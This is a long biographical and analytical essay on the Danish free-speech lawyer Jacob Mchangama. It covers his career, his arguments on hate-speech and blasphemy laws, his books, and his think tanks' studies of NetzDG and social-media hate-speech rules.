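# Jacob Mchangama: career, writings and the path to generative AI

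## Legal training and free-speech advocacy in Denmark

Jacob Mchangama is a Danish human rights lawyer and writer on freedom of expression. He founded Justitia, a think tank in Copenhagen, in 2014. He now directs The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University in the United States, where he is also a research professor of political science. He has made a podcast on the history of free speech, written one book on the subject and co-written another.

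Mchangama's work extends to artificial intelligence because the companies that build chatbots have to decide what the systems may produce about religion, race or politics. Like social media companies before them, they write these decisions into rules that no legislature votes on. He proposes measuring such rules against the free-speech standards in human rights treaties, an idea he reached after years of argument, much of it in Denmark, about what those treaties allow and whether their drafters got them right.

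### From corporate law to a think tank

Mchangama graduated in law from the University of Copenhagen in 2003. A year later he completed a master's degree in human rights and democratisation at the European Inter-University Centre, with stays in Venice and in Strasbourg, the seat of the European Court of Human Rights. According to Powerbase's *Jacob Mchangama*, which summarises a staff biography from 2010, he then went into commercial practice, first as an assistant lawyer at Eversheds from 2004 to 2007, working mainly on mergers and venture capital, and then for a year in the corporate finance department of Plesner, a large Danish firm, where he joined the bar. From 2005 he also taught human rights part-time at the University of Copenhagen, where Global Voices Advox's *Jacob Mchangama* lists him as an external lecturer.

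In 2008 Mchangama's sideline became his job when he joined CEPOS, the Center for Political Studies in Copenhagen, as head of legal affairs. He stayed for six years. CEPOS describes itself as a classical liberal, free-market think tank, and it lists freedom of expression beside private property and freedom of contract among the rights it works for. Its *Donor principles* allow it to take money only from private donors, exclude political parties, and give donors no influence over its conclusions. The essays Mchangama wrote there treat rights mainly as limits on what a state may do to a person, which is also CEPOS's view. Readers who consider housing or health care rights of equal standing will not accept that premise. In the same years he co-founded Fri Debat ("Free Debate"), a Danish network that defends free expression.

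### The cartoon crisis

By then, the Danish cartoon controversy had given Mchangama his subject, free speech. On 30 September 2005 the newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* printed twelve cartoons, some of which showed the Prophet Muhammad. Flemming Rose, its culture editor, had commissioned them to find out whether illustrators were censoring themselves. In an essay written two decades later, Mchangama lists the incidents that led to the test: an Islamic fundamentalist had murdered the film-maker Theo van Gogh in Amsterdam, attackers had beaten a Danish university lecturer who recited from the Quran in class, and a children's author could not find an illustrator for a book about the Prophet.

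The crisis came months later, in early 2006, when crowds attacked Danish embassies in Syria and Lebanon and riots broke out from Nigeria to Indonesia. RealClearReligion's *Islam and Free Speech in Denmark* (2020) puts the deaths at 200 or more, the vast majority in Nigeria. Danish prosecutors and courts rejected requests from Muslim organisations to try the newspaper for blasphemy, hate speech and defamation.

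Until then, free speech had been "like breathing the air", Mchangama told Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in the spring of 2026. He had seen it as a value that Danes had already won and did not need to think about. It unsettled him that people were willing to kill over drawings, and that many Danes responded that perhaps free speech did not include a right to offend, especially when the people offended were a vulnerable minority. He also saw the left and right switch positions. The left was wary of free speech while the dispute was about Muslim immigrants. When a centre-right government later wanted to restrict "hate preachers", people on the right who had been absolutists during the cartoon affair were ready to compromise, while people on the left protested that this went much too far.

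In Reason's *Still Rotten* (2010), Mchangama and the journalist Lars Hvidberg recalled that the right-wing populist Danish People's Party had introduced a bill in 2006 to outlaw burning the Danish flag, arguing that it would offend Danes. In 2010 the party introduced a bill to abolish Denmark's hate-speech law. A few months later its leader, Pia Kjærsgaard, proposed banning satellite dishes so that immigrants could not watch Al Jazeera. One party had therefore held both positions within a year, so the swap did not depend only on who was in government. The public was no more consistent. A solid majority of Danes supported the right to publish the cartoons, but 69 percent wanted to keep the hate-speech law, which Mchangama and Hvidberg read as covering the same kind of offence that the cartoons' critics complained of.

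The two writers are too hard on those critics. They ask whether the critics act "out of respect or fear", but at least one other motive is possible. An academic piece, *The Danish cartoon affair* (2006), argues that Europeans fail to recognise the treatment of Muslims as a form of racism. If that is right, the drawings are closer to vilification of an ethnic minority than to satire of a powerful church. The Danish Institute for Human Rights, a state-sponsored body, was disappointed that prosecutors brought no hate-speech case. Mchangama answers such arguments by saying that special protection treats Muslims as children and strengthens fundamentalists against the liberal Muslims, women and apostates whom they threaten most.

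### What the law permits

Most of what he wrote next draws on two articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 UN treaty that binds the states that ratify it. Article 19 protects freedom of expression and allows a state to restrict it only if the restriction passes a three-part test. The law must clearly define what it forbids (legality); serve an aim listed in the article, such as the rights of others, national security or public order (legitimacy); and be the least intrusive means of achieving that aim (necessity). A law that fined people for "disrespecting" a religion would probably fail the legality test, because speakers could not know in advance what counts as disrespect. A precisely worded ban could still fail the necessity test if police protection or public rebuttal would achieve the same aim.

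By contrast, Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The word "hostility" is troublesome because, unlike discrimination and violence, hostility is an attitude, and a court has to guess whether a speech was likely to produce it.

American law imposes no such duty. The United States entered a reservation to Article 20 when it ratified the Covenant, and since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) its Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment lets the state punish advocacy of lawbreaking only where the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Section 266b of the Danish penal code, by contrast, allows up to two years in prison for public statements that threaten, deride or degrade a group because of its race, faith or sexual orientation,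 among other traits. Someone who tells a public meeting that a religious group is contemptible, without urging any action, could be prosecuted in Copenhagen but not in Ohio. Public opinion differs similarly. According to survey figures from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, 77 percent of Americans support a right to offend religious feelings, against a median of 46 percent across European countries.

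### The essays of 2011 to 2013

Mchangama's *The Sordid Origin of Hate-Speech Laws*, a 2011 essay in the Hoover Institution's journal *Policy Review*, traces Article 20(2) to the Soviet bloc. While UN delegates drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, the Soviet Union repeatedly but unsuccessfully proposed clauses against intolerant and "fascist" speech. When other delegates objected that nobody could define fascism, the Soviet delegate defined it as "the bloody dictatorship of the most reactionary section of capitalism and monopolies". Britain argued that governments should be allowed, but not required, to restrict publications that advocate violence.

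The Soviet Union and its allies did better in the negotiations on the Covenant. The first draft of the hatred clause covered only incitement to violence, but they pressed for a broader clause over the protests of Eleanor Roosevelt, the American delegate. She called the language "extremely dangerous" and feared that governments would use it to punish all criticism. A General Assembly committee adopted the present wording by 52 votes to 19, with 12 abstentions. The United States, Britain, Canada and all five Nordic countries, including Denmark, voted against it.

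European states later adopted the laws they had opposed, introducing or widening many of them in the 1970s. Mchangama concludes that in doing so they lost the standing to object when other governments read the same clause more broadly. He could cite a recent example from the UN review of Denmark in May 2011, when Egypt, Indonesia, Pakistan and others complained that Denmark enforced its hate-speech law too little, and Pakistan's delegate said the cartoons had violated Articles 19 and 20.

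The point about lost standing is strong. The argument from origins is weaker, since where a law came from does not decide whether it is a good law. Mchangama half concedes this when he writes that most of today's supporters share neither the ideology nor the methods of the communist states. The history is also more complicated than the essay's title suggests. France wanted a ban on incitement to discrimination, Belgium supplied the wording on incitement in the Universal Declaration, and the defenders of Article 20 had the Holocaust in recent memory. Denmark's section 266b goes back to 1939, when parliament acted against antisemitic agitation. Mchangama also cites Yugoslavia, which punished incitement to hatred with up to ten years in prison and still ended in ethnic cleansing. This shows that such a law cannot prevent atrocity by itself, but few of its defenders would claim that it can.

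The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron later put the case for hate-speech laws to Mchangama in *Some Questions for Jacob Mchangama* (Cato Unbound, 2018). Waldron wrote that countries with such laws also consider themselves strongly committed to free speech, and think they can reconcile the two much as Americans reconcile the First Amendment with laws on defamation or child pornography. Mchangama objects that "hatred" is too elastic a word to define the limits of speech, and that whoever holds power will stretch it. He told York about a recent case in which Berlin police arrested an Israeli Jewish woman four times, in the name of fighting antisemitism, over a placard that accused Israel of genocide. The case is a telling example of misuse, though a defender of hate-speech laws could answer that it calls for a narrower law and better policing.

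His second target was a diplomatic truce at the UN over "defamation of religions". From 1999 the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), a bloc of 57 mainly Muslim-majority states, had sponsored resolutions against such defamation. Support dwindled: the UN's human rights commission backed the 2003 resolution by 32 votes to 14, but its successor, the Human Rights Council, backed the 2010 one by only 20 to 17. In 2011 the Council adopted Resolution 16/18, which deals with intolerance towards believers and leaves out defamation. Human Rights First's *Groundbreaking Consensus Reached to Abandon Global Blasphemy Code at the United Nations* called it "a huge achievement".

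In National Review's *A Questionable Victory for Free Speech* (2013), Mchangama called the consensus "a charade" and compared two speeches from the same week. Pakistan's delegate, speaking for the OIC, classed defamation of religions as a manifestation of religious hatred, which would bring it under Article 20(2). A day later the American diplomat Esther Brimmer praised Resolution 16/18 and recommended more speech, not less, as the remedy for hate. Mchangama wanted Washington to say openly that the two readings were incompatible, and to cite the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant and holds that it protects blasphemy. His emphasis had shifted noticeably since 2011, when he treated the hatred clause as a Soviet legacy. He now relied on the Committee's reading of the Covenant, which protects speakers better than many European states do.

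Later research supports Mchangama's diagnosis. Telle (2022), in *UN Resolution 16/18 and the Istanbul Process*, calls the resolution a "fragile compromise" and the follow-up meetings a disappointment. Telle also finds it hard to blame OIC diplomats for asking why religious feelings are protected from offence in Europe but not in their own countries, which is close to Mchangama's complaint about European double standards. But Telle disagrees with him about the remedy, arguing that the fixation on what to criminalise has overshadowed the resolution's practical measures against discrimination. The resolution's text also favours the American side more than Mchangama acknowledged, since the only speech it lets states criminalise is incitement to imminent violence.

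Mchangama's third, broader argument was against the proliferation of human rights. He had complained of their "continuous inflation" in National Review in 2012, and developed the idea in a July 2013 *Foreign Affairs* essay with the international lawyer Guglielmo Verdirame, which is reproduced in Madan's *The danger of human rights proliferation*. The Freedom Rights Project, a research group the two had co-founded, counted 64 human rights agreements under the UN and the Council of Europe, containing 1,377 provisions. He and Verdirame argued that people cannot demand their rights when there are too many to follow, and that vague collective rights, such as a right to "international solidarity", give repressive governments something to champion while they jail their critics. In June 2013 the Human Rights Council passed a Cuban resolution on that right by 32 votes to 15. Freedom House, an American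 group that rates countries' liberties, classed only ten of the 32 supporters as "free", compared with 14 of the 15 opponents.

Erik Voeten, a political scientist at Georgetown University, agreed in Washington Monthly (2013) that the institutions needed reform but found many of the examples unconvincing. The essay blames the European Court of Human Rights' troubles with Britain partly on the court's habit of inventing new rights, but those disputes concerned the right to vote and protection from torture, both traditional rights. The Universal Declaration already included a right to "rest and leisure". Voeten also doubted that votes in the Council give dictators real cover. The voting figures show which states favor the newer rights, but not that anyone's older rights suffered as a result. The essay's main evidence for that harm is a seven-year decline in Freedom House's measure of civil and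 political liberty, which could have many causes.

### Justitia, blasphemy and the Quran

Mchangama left CEPOS and founded Justitia in August 2014. On Think Tanks, a directory of such organisations, lists it as a non-profit and as Denmark's first judicial think tank, meaning one that works on law and legal rights. Justitia says its mission is to promote the rule of law and fundamental rights in Denmark and abroad, and it wants to set the agenda of public debate as well as take part in it. Nina Palesa Bonde, a former acting High Court judge, took over its free-speech programme in February 2026. She told Bøgelund (2026) that one measurable success would be to strengthen Justitia's independence by finding funds for more and larger research projects.

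As director of the young think tank, Mchangama opposed Denmark's blasphemy ban. Section 140 of the penal code threatened up to four months in prison for publicly mocking or insulting the doctrines or worship of a lawful religious community. Prosecutors brought no charges when an artist burned a Bible on public television in 1997, but in February 2017 a prosecutor charged a man who had posted a video of himself burning a Quran, the first such case since 1971. In *Denmark’s revived blasphemy ban*, written for the magazine *Index on Censorship*, Mchangama stressed how odd the charge was in a country where 19 percent of people consider religion important in their daily lives. In *The Washington Post* that April, he pointed out that Denmark, first in the world in a 2016 ranking for the rule of law, shared a ban on blasphemy with Iran and Pakistan.

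Parliament repealed section 140 in June 2017, with eight of its nine parties in favour. Mchangama's influence on the repeal is hard to judge. Earlier repeal bills had failed, and the prosecution probably changed more minds than any article, since it showed that a law long treated as obsolete could still be enforced. He was an established figure in the debate regardless. Nordiske Mediedager's *Jacob Mchangama* records that he sat on the government's independent commission on freedom of expression from 2018 to 2020. RealClearReligion read an opinion poll in the commission's report as suggesting that the tension behind the cartoon crisis remained.

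The repeal held for six years. In December 2023, after a series of Quran burnings in Denmark and Sweden, parliament passed what Danes call the "Quran law", which made it a crime to treat the scripture of a recognised religion improperly in public. The government justified the law on security grounds, since the burnings had brought threats against Denmark and damaged its relations with Muslim countries. Supporters could add that the ban is narrow, because it covers what people do to a book and leaves them free to criticise the faith in speech, in print or in cartoons. The ban can also be defended on grounds unrelated to threats. Telle recalls Pope Francis's remark that a friend who insulted his mother should expect a punch, and takes from it that believers have an intimate relation to sacred figures and objects, so that insulting these is more than disagreeing with an idea.

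Mchangama wrote against the plan that August. Reason's index of his articles, *Jacob Mchangama*, describes the piece as being about a cabinet minister who once defended the right to blaspheme and now wanted a crackdown. The title of a later commentary, listed in The Future of Free Speech's *Jacob Mchangama*, calls the prosecution of Quran burners a "capitulation to blasphemy laws". The reasoning goes back to the 2010 essay with Hvidberg, where the two warned that if a violent reaction is enough to make speech illegal, people who dislike some speech have a reason to react violently (the heckler's veto).

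Under the three-part test, the dispute is about necessity. Article 19 accepts security and public order as aims, and the open question is whether a state may silence a speaker when the danger comes from people who take offence. Mchangama's answer is persuasive over the long run, because other groups learn from each concession that threats work. It is less useful to a minister who must protect embassy staff this month, and most of those who died in 2006 were in Nigeria, far from Denmark.

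Before joining Justitia, Bonde had also attacked the Quran law, calling it a scimitar blow to free speech. Her first task there is to survey with Mchangama how conditions for free speech in Denmark have changed recently.

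## The podcast, the books and the historical argument

Mchangama began publishing his history of free speech as a podcast, *Clear and Present Danger*, in January 2018. FIRE, an American free-speech group, supported the podcast. He was a visiting fellow there at the time and is now a senior fellow. FIRE started in 1999 as the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education and spent two decades defending speech at colleges and universities. In 2022 it took up cases beyond campus and renamed itself the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression. In 2018 Mchangama was also a visiting scholar at Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression Center.

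The cartoon crisis had shown Mchangama how easily people swap sides on free speech. In *Announcing 'Clear and Present Danger'* (2018) he wrote that the subject had "gone tribal", and that both camps relied on slogans they had never examined. Defenders of free speech credit Voltaire with the line about defending to the death the right to say what one disapproves of, though a biographer wrote it in the 20th century. Their opponents say that nobody may shout fire in a crowded theatre, unaware that Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes used the image in a 1919 opinion to justify convicting socialists who had distributed pamphlets against the draft. The podcast takes its title from that opinion.

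The podcast's first episode, on ancient Athens, came out on 1 February 2018, and its fortieth came out two years later. Sue Curry Jansen (2022), a media scholar, credits the podcast with creating the audience and the support for a book. Basic Books published that book, *Free Speech: A History from Socrates to Social Media*, in February 2022.

### Elite panic and the printing press

The book is organised around "free speech entropy", the idea that leaders of any political system, however enlightened, sooner or later convince themselves that free speech has gone too far. New media often trigger this by giving a voice to people who had none. The old gatekeepers of opinion then fear that the newcomers will manipulate the masses with dangerous ideas and upset the social order, a reaction Mchangama calls "elite panic". He sees it as part of a very old dispute between an egalitarian idea of free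 speech, which includes everyone, and an elitist one. Cicero, for example, wanted free speech for the "best men" in the Senate and had only contempt for shopkeepers. Mchangama argues that the controls elites impose end up silencing people with little power.

Early printing went through all of these steps. *The Endless Struggle Between Censorship and Free Speech* (Rohde, 2022) gives the book's figures. Europe had 1,700 printing workshops by 1500, half a century after Gutenberg's invention, and printers produced about 80 million books between 1501 and 1550. In 1424 a manuscript could be worth as much as a farm, but by the 1530s a pamphlet cost the same as a loaf of bread. In 1487 Pope Innocent VIII ordered all Christendom to stop the misuse of the press for "pernicious writing", and in 1515 Leo X forbade printers to publish anything without prior permission. Even Erasmus, who wrote a great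 deal for the presses, complained in 1525 that printers were filling the world with libellous and subversive pamphlets.

Martin Luther, whom the Church had tried to silence, later tried to suppress weaker dissenters. In 1528 he urged the authorities in Saxony to ban the books of the Anabaptists, a radical Protestant movement, and two years later he supported the death penalty for sedition and blasphemy. Mchangama calls such selective defence of free speech "Milton's Curse", after John Milton, the poet who attacked the licensing of books in *Areopagitica* and later became a licensor.

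The word "panic" is partly wrong here, because the popes were right to be afraid. Print helped break the Church's hold on much of northern Europe. It also spread hatred, including a late pamphlet in which Luther told readers to set fire to synagogues. In April 2026 Mchangama told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that a good deal of what people printed in the first 300 years was probably hateful or false. The case is better evidence about the controls on printing than about panic. Those controls protected the authorities' own position and were used against dissenters.

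### Do old panics discredit new ones?

Jansen calls the book "extraordinary" but says that Mchangama deliberately commits presentism, a cardinal sin among historians, by polishing the past for present use. She finds the entropy theory "reductive" because it uses a constant of human psychology to explain what historians would explain by differences between periods. If she is right, it is risky to draw conclusions about the present from the past. *The New York Times* worried in 1858 that the transatlantic telegraph was "too fast for the truth", but that tells us little about whether social media are harmless. A history of panics is also a selective sample, because it collects alarms that now look foolish and is less likely to include dangers that people underestimated. Reaction's *Free Speech a history review* calls the book probably the best history of its subject but adds that it is "not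 entirely clear where that gets us".

A recent forecast is a better test than the Erasmus example because it can be checked. In *Elite Panic and the Push to Regulate "Misinformation"* (2026), Mchangama and Jeff Kosseff, an American legal scholar, look back at 2024, when some 2 billion people could vote in national or European elections. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, had warned that AI deepfakes of politicians could work like "an atomic bomb" on voters' preferences. The Commission sent stern letters to the platforms and dispatched crisis units, but the catastrophe did not happen. Officials can reply that the precautions helped, and the AI systems of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

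In the book, Mchangama concedes that hateful speech can lead to real harm, but says it "does not necessarily follow" that restrictions are an effective remedy. This is the most careful version of his argument. It does not depend on the fears being exaggerated, so the important evidence is the record of past restrictions.

### The Weimar Republic

Supporters of hate-speech laws often argue that democrats in interwar Germany gave the Nazis the freedom to destroy democracy. Mchangama calls this argument the "Weimar fallacy". In *The Totalitarian Temptation*, an episode of Clear and Present Danger, he describes a republic that protected free expression in its constitution but still tried hard to suppress its enemies. FIRE points to a 1922 law that let the authorities censor advocacy of violence, and to 99 Nazi newspapers they closed in Prussia within two years. Prussia imposed 284 temporary newspaper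 bans in 1932 alone. The Nazis used speaking bans and trials to attract attention. Once in office, Hitler used the constitution and existing laws to suspend free speech and lock up opponents.

This refutes the claim that the republic fell because nobody tried to silence the Nazis. It is much harder to establish whether the bans helped them. According to the same episode, the authorities failed to enforce bans on violent right-wing paramilitaries, so one could equally conclude that the republic was too soft on violence. Hitler's use of emergency powers is also a better argument against emergency powers than against a narrow law on incitement.

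The case for post-war hate-speech laws rests on more than the fall of the Weimar Republic. The Third Bit's blog essay *Free Speech and Hate Speech* (2026) notes that the Nuremberg tribunal convicted the publisher Julius Streicher for incitement, although he had ordered no killings. On this view, propaganda that dehumanises a group is itself a wrong to its victims. Mchangama's point about making martyrs of the Nazis does not answer that argument. Jansen likewise faults him for not answering Jeremy Waldron and the legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon, who both treat hate speech as close to an act because it aims to intimidate and marginalise its targets.

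Mchangama cites present-day research that links free expression in democracies to less violent extremism, and a 2017 study that attributes far-right violence in Western Europe partly to public repression of the radical right. He told Mounk that right-wing extremism in Germany had grown for a decade while successive governments toughened the law. That trend shows that the laws have not solved the problem, but not that they made it worse, since rising extremism is also a reason to pass them.

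### A rival history

The historian Fara Dabhoiwala (2025) gives a less flattering account in *What Is Free Speech?*, arguing that the ideal owes its rise more to greed and other venal interests than to high principle, and that the powerful use it as a weapon. Mchangama (2025), in *Who Has Free Speech?*, replied that Dabhoiwala overlooks how marginalised groups have used free speech against power. He made the same point to York, saying that the American women who campaigned for the vote had speech but no political or economic power. His hero is Frederick Douglass, the escaped slave whose speeches won people over to abolition.

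The two histories are compatible up to a point, since a printer may want freedom for profit and an abolitionist may use the same press. But Jansen observes that until the 20th century the people who could take part in public debate were mostly propertied white men, and she thinks Mchangama never fully resolves that tension. Among other reviewers, Publishers Weekly found the case for free discourse in *Free Speech* persuasive, while the Irish news site Gript complained that he drifts between freedom of the press and the free speech of every citizen. That objection is fair for the chapters on print, which cover a time when the rules mostly bound printers and many people could not read.

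### The second book

Mchangama wrote *The Future of Free Speech* (Johns Hopkins University Press, April 2026) with Kosseff, an authority on Section 230, the American law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. It begins roughly where the first book stops, with the "free speech recession", Mchangama's name for the worldwide decline in protection of free expression. He dates the preceding golden age from the late 1970s to the early 2000s. The share of countries Freedom House rated free rose from 32 percent in 1979 to 46 percent in 2003. In 2019, by contrast, media censorship intensified in a record 37 countries.

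Mounk objected that it has never been easier for ordinary people to publish or look things up. Mchangama agreed, but said that democracies had changed their attitude to free speech. They once saw it as an advantage over authoritarian states, but after Islamic State's online propaganda, the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election, they came to see it as a Trojan horse for their enemies. The recession is therefore a decline in legal and political protection, which can continue while the volume of speech grows.

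In *A Review of The Future of Free Speech*, Michael Conklin, who teaches business law in Texas, doubts that anyone can measure a loss of free speech. He asks how anyone could compare the loss when a small country forbids its citizens to criticise the government with the loss when a slightly larger one shields a religion from criticism. An index that ranks countries has to settle such questions by choosing weights. The individual abuses that Mchangama and Kosseff document are easier to establish. Some of the first people Britain prosecuted under its 1965 law against incitement to racial hatred belonged to the Black Power movement. About a third of the people who have lost events or platforms in Germany since 2022 over allegedly antisemitic posts are Jewish. In *How Hate-Speech Laws Crush Dissent Everywhere* (2026), Mchangama and Kosseff add that hate-speech laws in democracies help autocrats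 justify their own crackdowns.

Mchangama admits that free-speech advocates tend to quote John Stuart Mill at frightened people and offer them nothing practical. The book's main answer is counter-speech, which means replying to hateful or false speech instead of removing it. When racists abused a black weather presenter on Brazilian television, a campaign group printed their comments on billboards in the neighbourhoods where they lived, with the names blurred. Some of the commenters deleted their posts, and one apologised. The Swedish journalist Mina Dennert founded the "I am here" movement, whose roughly 150,000 volunteers in 15 countries answer hateful comments together, mainly to support the targets and sway the undecided. Daryl Davis, a black musician, has persuaded about 200 members to leave the Ku Klux Klan.

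To counter disinformation, the authors recommend Taiwan's crowd-sourced fact-checking. It inspired Twitter's Birdwatch, now Community Notes on X, where users attach corrections to misleading posts. None of these measures requires an official definition of hate speech, which answers Mchangama's old complaint about the word "hatred". The drawback is that volunteers, often from the groups under attack, must do the work. Mchangama cites data suggesting that counter-speech can be effective, but he does not call it a panacea. Davis's method in particular depends on a rare kind of person. Conklin, by contrast, complains that the authors defend hateful speech only as the lesser evil, when it also lets citizens learn what their neighbours really believe.

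### The dispute with Jonathan Haidt

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argues in *The Anxious Generation* that social media use causes anxiety and depression and that a phone-based childhood has produced an international epidemic of mental illness among adolescents. The book inspired Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, in force since December 2025. According to Mediated Trust's *To age-gate or not to age-gate?*, eight countries have or are about to introduce such limits, and another 34 are considering them.

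Mchangama and Kosseff (2026) answered Haidt in *The Timeless Fear of Corrupting the Youth*, the same week a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay $6 million to a woman who said that using their platforms as a child had left her addicted. They open with Socrates, whom an Athenian jury condemned for corrupting the young. The parallel is loose, because the Athenians feared a man's ideas and Haidt fears what a product does to children's health. The research they cite is more relevant. A 2024 review by a committee of the US National Academies found potential harms but "did not support the conclusion" that social media changes adolescent health at the population level.

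That finding does not rule out serious harm to some children. In 2023 Vivek Murthy, then US Surgeon General, said there was not enough evidence to call social media safe. Much of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Murthy's standard suits a consumer product, and Haidt's supporters often compare social media to tobacco. Mchangama rejects the comparison on the grounds that tobacco has no benefits, whereas teenagers learn languages and keep up friendships online. He told York that he has long admired Haidt but now sees in Haidt's campaign the motivated reasoning that his earlier books warned against.

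The objection to age checks is stronger than the objection to the science. A site that must keep children out has to check the age of adults too, which can take away their anonymity. *The Federalist Papers* and important works by Spinoza and Voltaire appeared without their writers' names. In *Restricting Speech By Purportedly Protecting Children* (2026), Mchangama and Kosseff recall that Russia cited child protection to justify its 2012 power to blacklist websites without a court order. Haidt praised Indonesia's age limit, although Indonesia had already used child protection to ban gay dating apps. Here the history is directly relevant because it concerns what governments do with a power once they have it. Supporters can reply that Australia has independent courts and that a well-designed check need not reveal a user's name.

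Early results from Australia offer some support for both sides. Mediated Trust's *Killing the chicken to scare the monkey* reports that about seven in ten parents whose child had an account before the ban said the child still had it.

### Artificial intelligence in the second book

Mchangama and Kosseff are calm about AI spreading falsehoods but much less calm about AI censoring speech. The publisher's summary, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Jacob Mchangama & Jeff Kosseff Guest-Blogging* (2026), warns of AI systems that remove speech faster and on a larger scale than any earlier censorship. They also write that the combination of AI and neurotechnology "brings us closer to a dystopian reality". Conklin finds this alarmist and uses their own method against them, recalling that Plato distrusted writing and that many 19th-century doctors resisted anaesthesia. They could reply that they fear concentrated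 power, which has a long record of abuse, but that is also a forecast about a new technology and needs the same kind of evidence they demand of Haidt.

Conklin also wants a clearer line between government and corporate censorship, since American law treats a private firm's choice of what to publish as part of its own freedom. Mchangama wrote in the first book that no government in history had controlled so much of what so many people say, in real time, as Facebook and Twitter do. That scale explains why he worries about companies' rules on speech, but it does not by itself give users a right against the company.

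## The Future of Free Speech and its tests of platform rules

Mchangama started The Future of Free Speech in 2020 as a project within Justitia, in partnership with political scientists from Aarhus University. They wanted to know why protection of free speech was declining around the world, and whether the harms people cite to justify restrictions are real. Much of the work since then has involved counting laws, platform rules, deleted comments and survey answers.

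### From Copenhagen to Nashville

Accounts differ on when Mchangama took the project to the United States. Wikipedia gives 2022, while he said in spring 2026 that he had moved three years earlier. The Future of Free Speech's *Audited Financial Statements* (2025) gives some basis for both dates, since the founders set up the American organisation in Tennessee in December 2022 but it began work only in 2023. Vanderbilt Magazine's *Speaking Freely* (2025) also puts his arrival in 2023. The launch announcement, Business Wire's *Global think tank Justitia opens first U.S. office at Vanderbilt*, described the office as a branch of Justitia led by Mchangama, Justitia's chief executive, who would also join the faculty as a research professor. The Future of Free Speech's *Who We Are* now describes the organisation as an independent, non-partisan think tank located at the university.

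The Future of Free Speech is legally separate from Justitia in Copenhagen, but the two share an executive director and two board members. Djøfbladet's *Fra landsretten til tænketank* (February 2026) still named Mchangama as Justitia's director, so he runs both. Justitia also raises money for the project and passed on $303,006 of it in 2024. Vanderbilt gave $335,999 that year, plus free office space worth $65,106. Justitia and Vanderbilt supplied all of the American organisation's income in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024, when income more than doubled to $987,183. In a January 2023 agreement, Vanderbilt promised the two think tanks $1.05 million over three years, and another $1.8 million if they raised matching funds.

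The remaining money comes from foundations and individuals. The Future of Free Speech's *Our Funding* quotes the Swedish Postcode Foundation as a supporter and states that the organisation keeps final authority over its methods and conclusions. The accounts also list a restricted gift from the Atlas Network, which supports free-market think tanks. Grantable, a site that compiles American tax filings, records $35,144 from FIRE in 2025 for a survey of Brazilian campuses. None of this shows a funder has shaped a finding, but an organisation founded to reverse a decline in free speech has a reason to find such a decline, so its studies need methods that outsiders can check.

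The Future of Free Speech also publishes practical material. The site menu of its *Global Survey 2025* (2025) lists a toolkit on disinformation, databases of hate-speech laws and cases, and a counter-speech toolkit in English, French, Swedish, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. The toolkits apply the second book's advice to answer hateful speech instead of removing it. That advice assumes people can safely reply in public, which some readers of the Arabic or Russian version cannot do.

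### The German law and its copies

In 2017 Germany adopted the Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG. It gave social media platforms 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" content and up to seven days to remove other unlawful content, with heavy fines for failure. The law relied on offences already in the German criminal code, including incitement, insult and religious defamation, but it made platforms decide without a judge whether a post was criminal. Deleting a post is the safer choice for a company, because it usually loses nothing by removing lawful content but may be fined for keeping unlawful content.

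In November 2019, Mchangama and Joelle Fiss published *The Digital Berlin Wall*, a Justitia report on the law. Its subtitle states the thesis that Germany had accidentally created a prototype for global online censorship. Another government could copy the deadlines and fines but apply them to its own list of offences, which might include criticism of the president. A second edition followed in September 2020. In *Scope Creep* (2023), Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou reported that more than twenty countries, many of them authoritarian, had copied the template.

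This repeats the complaint of his 2011 essay that European democracies set precedents they cannot then object to. He is convincing that such precedents give other governments diplomatic cover. It is less clear how much censorship the German law caused, because a government that already jails its critics hardly needs a German model to start deleting their posts. In May 2020 France passed the Avia law, which set a 24-hour deadline for removing "manifestly illicit" hate speech and fines of up to €1.25 million. A month later, its Constitutional Council found that the law restricted free expression unnecessarily and disproportionately. The danger of copying such laws depends largely on whether a country has a court that can rule against them.

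Justitia also tried to measure how much lawful speech is removed along with unlawful speech. In a 2020 study of the Facebook pages of Danish news media, it found that for each removed comment that was criminal, 36 removed comments were neither hateful nor offensive. Two years later it used an algorithm to search 63 million comments on the pages of Danish politicians and media, and found more than 900,000 "hateful attacks". Of a representative sample of 2,400, only 11 could be illegal under Danish law. (*Scope Creep* gives this as 0.066 percent of the total, but 11 in 2,400 is nearly half a percent.) The second result shows that most nasty comments are legal, but not that anyone deleted them. Neither study provides much evidence about the effects of NetzDG, which did not apply in Denmark.

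### How *Scope Creep* measured the rules

*Scope Creep* examined social media companies' own content policies rather than laws. Mchangama, Abby Fanlo and Natalie Alkiviadou tracked the hate-speech rules of Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube from each platform's founding to March 2023. They collected old terms of service and community guidelines mostly from the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, so some of their dates may be off by up to a year.

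Companies do not always label their hate-speech rules as such, so the researchers set criteria for which provisions to include. A provision qualified if it used the word "hate" or "hatred" about speech or content, or if it banned threats, incitement, attacks, discriminatory language or slurs aimed at people because of an identity-related characteristic. A general ban on offensive content did not qualify. For each year, the researchers recorded what kinds of content the rules covered and how many characteristics, such as race, religion or disability, they protected.

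The average policy protected fewer than five characteristics before 2011, eight by 2017 and twelve by 2020. The later lists include caste, pregnancy, veteran status and having been the victim of a major event. The policies also came to forbid more kinds of content. The selection below shows some of this growth, with the study's percentages converted into numbers of platforms out of eight.

| Content the rules prohibit | 2014 | 2018 | 2023 |
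|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech or hateful content, by name | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Incitement to violence or threats against a protected group | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Statements that a group is inferior | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Dehumanising language | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Denying or mocking historical atrocities | 0 | 1 | 4 |
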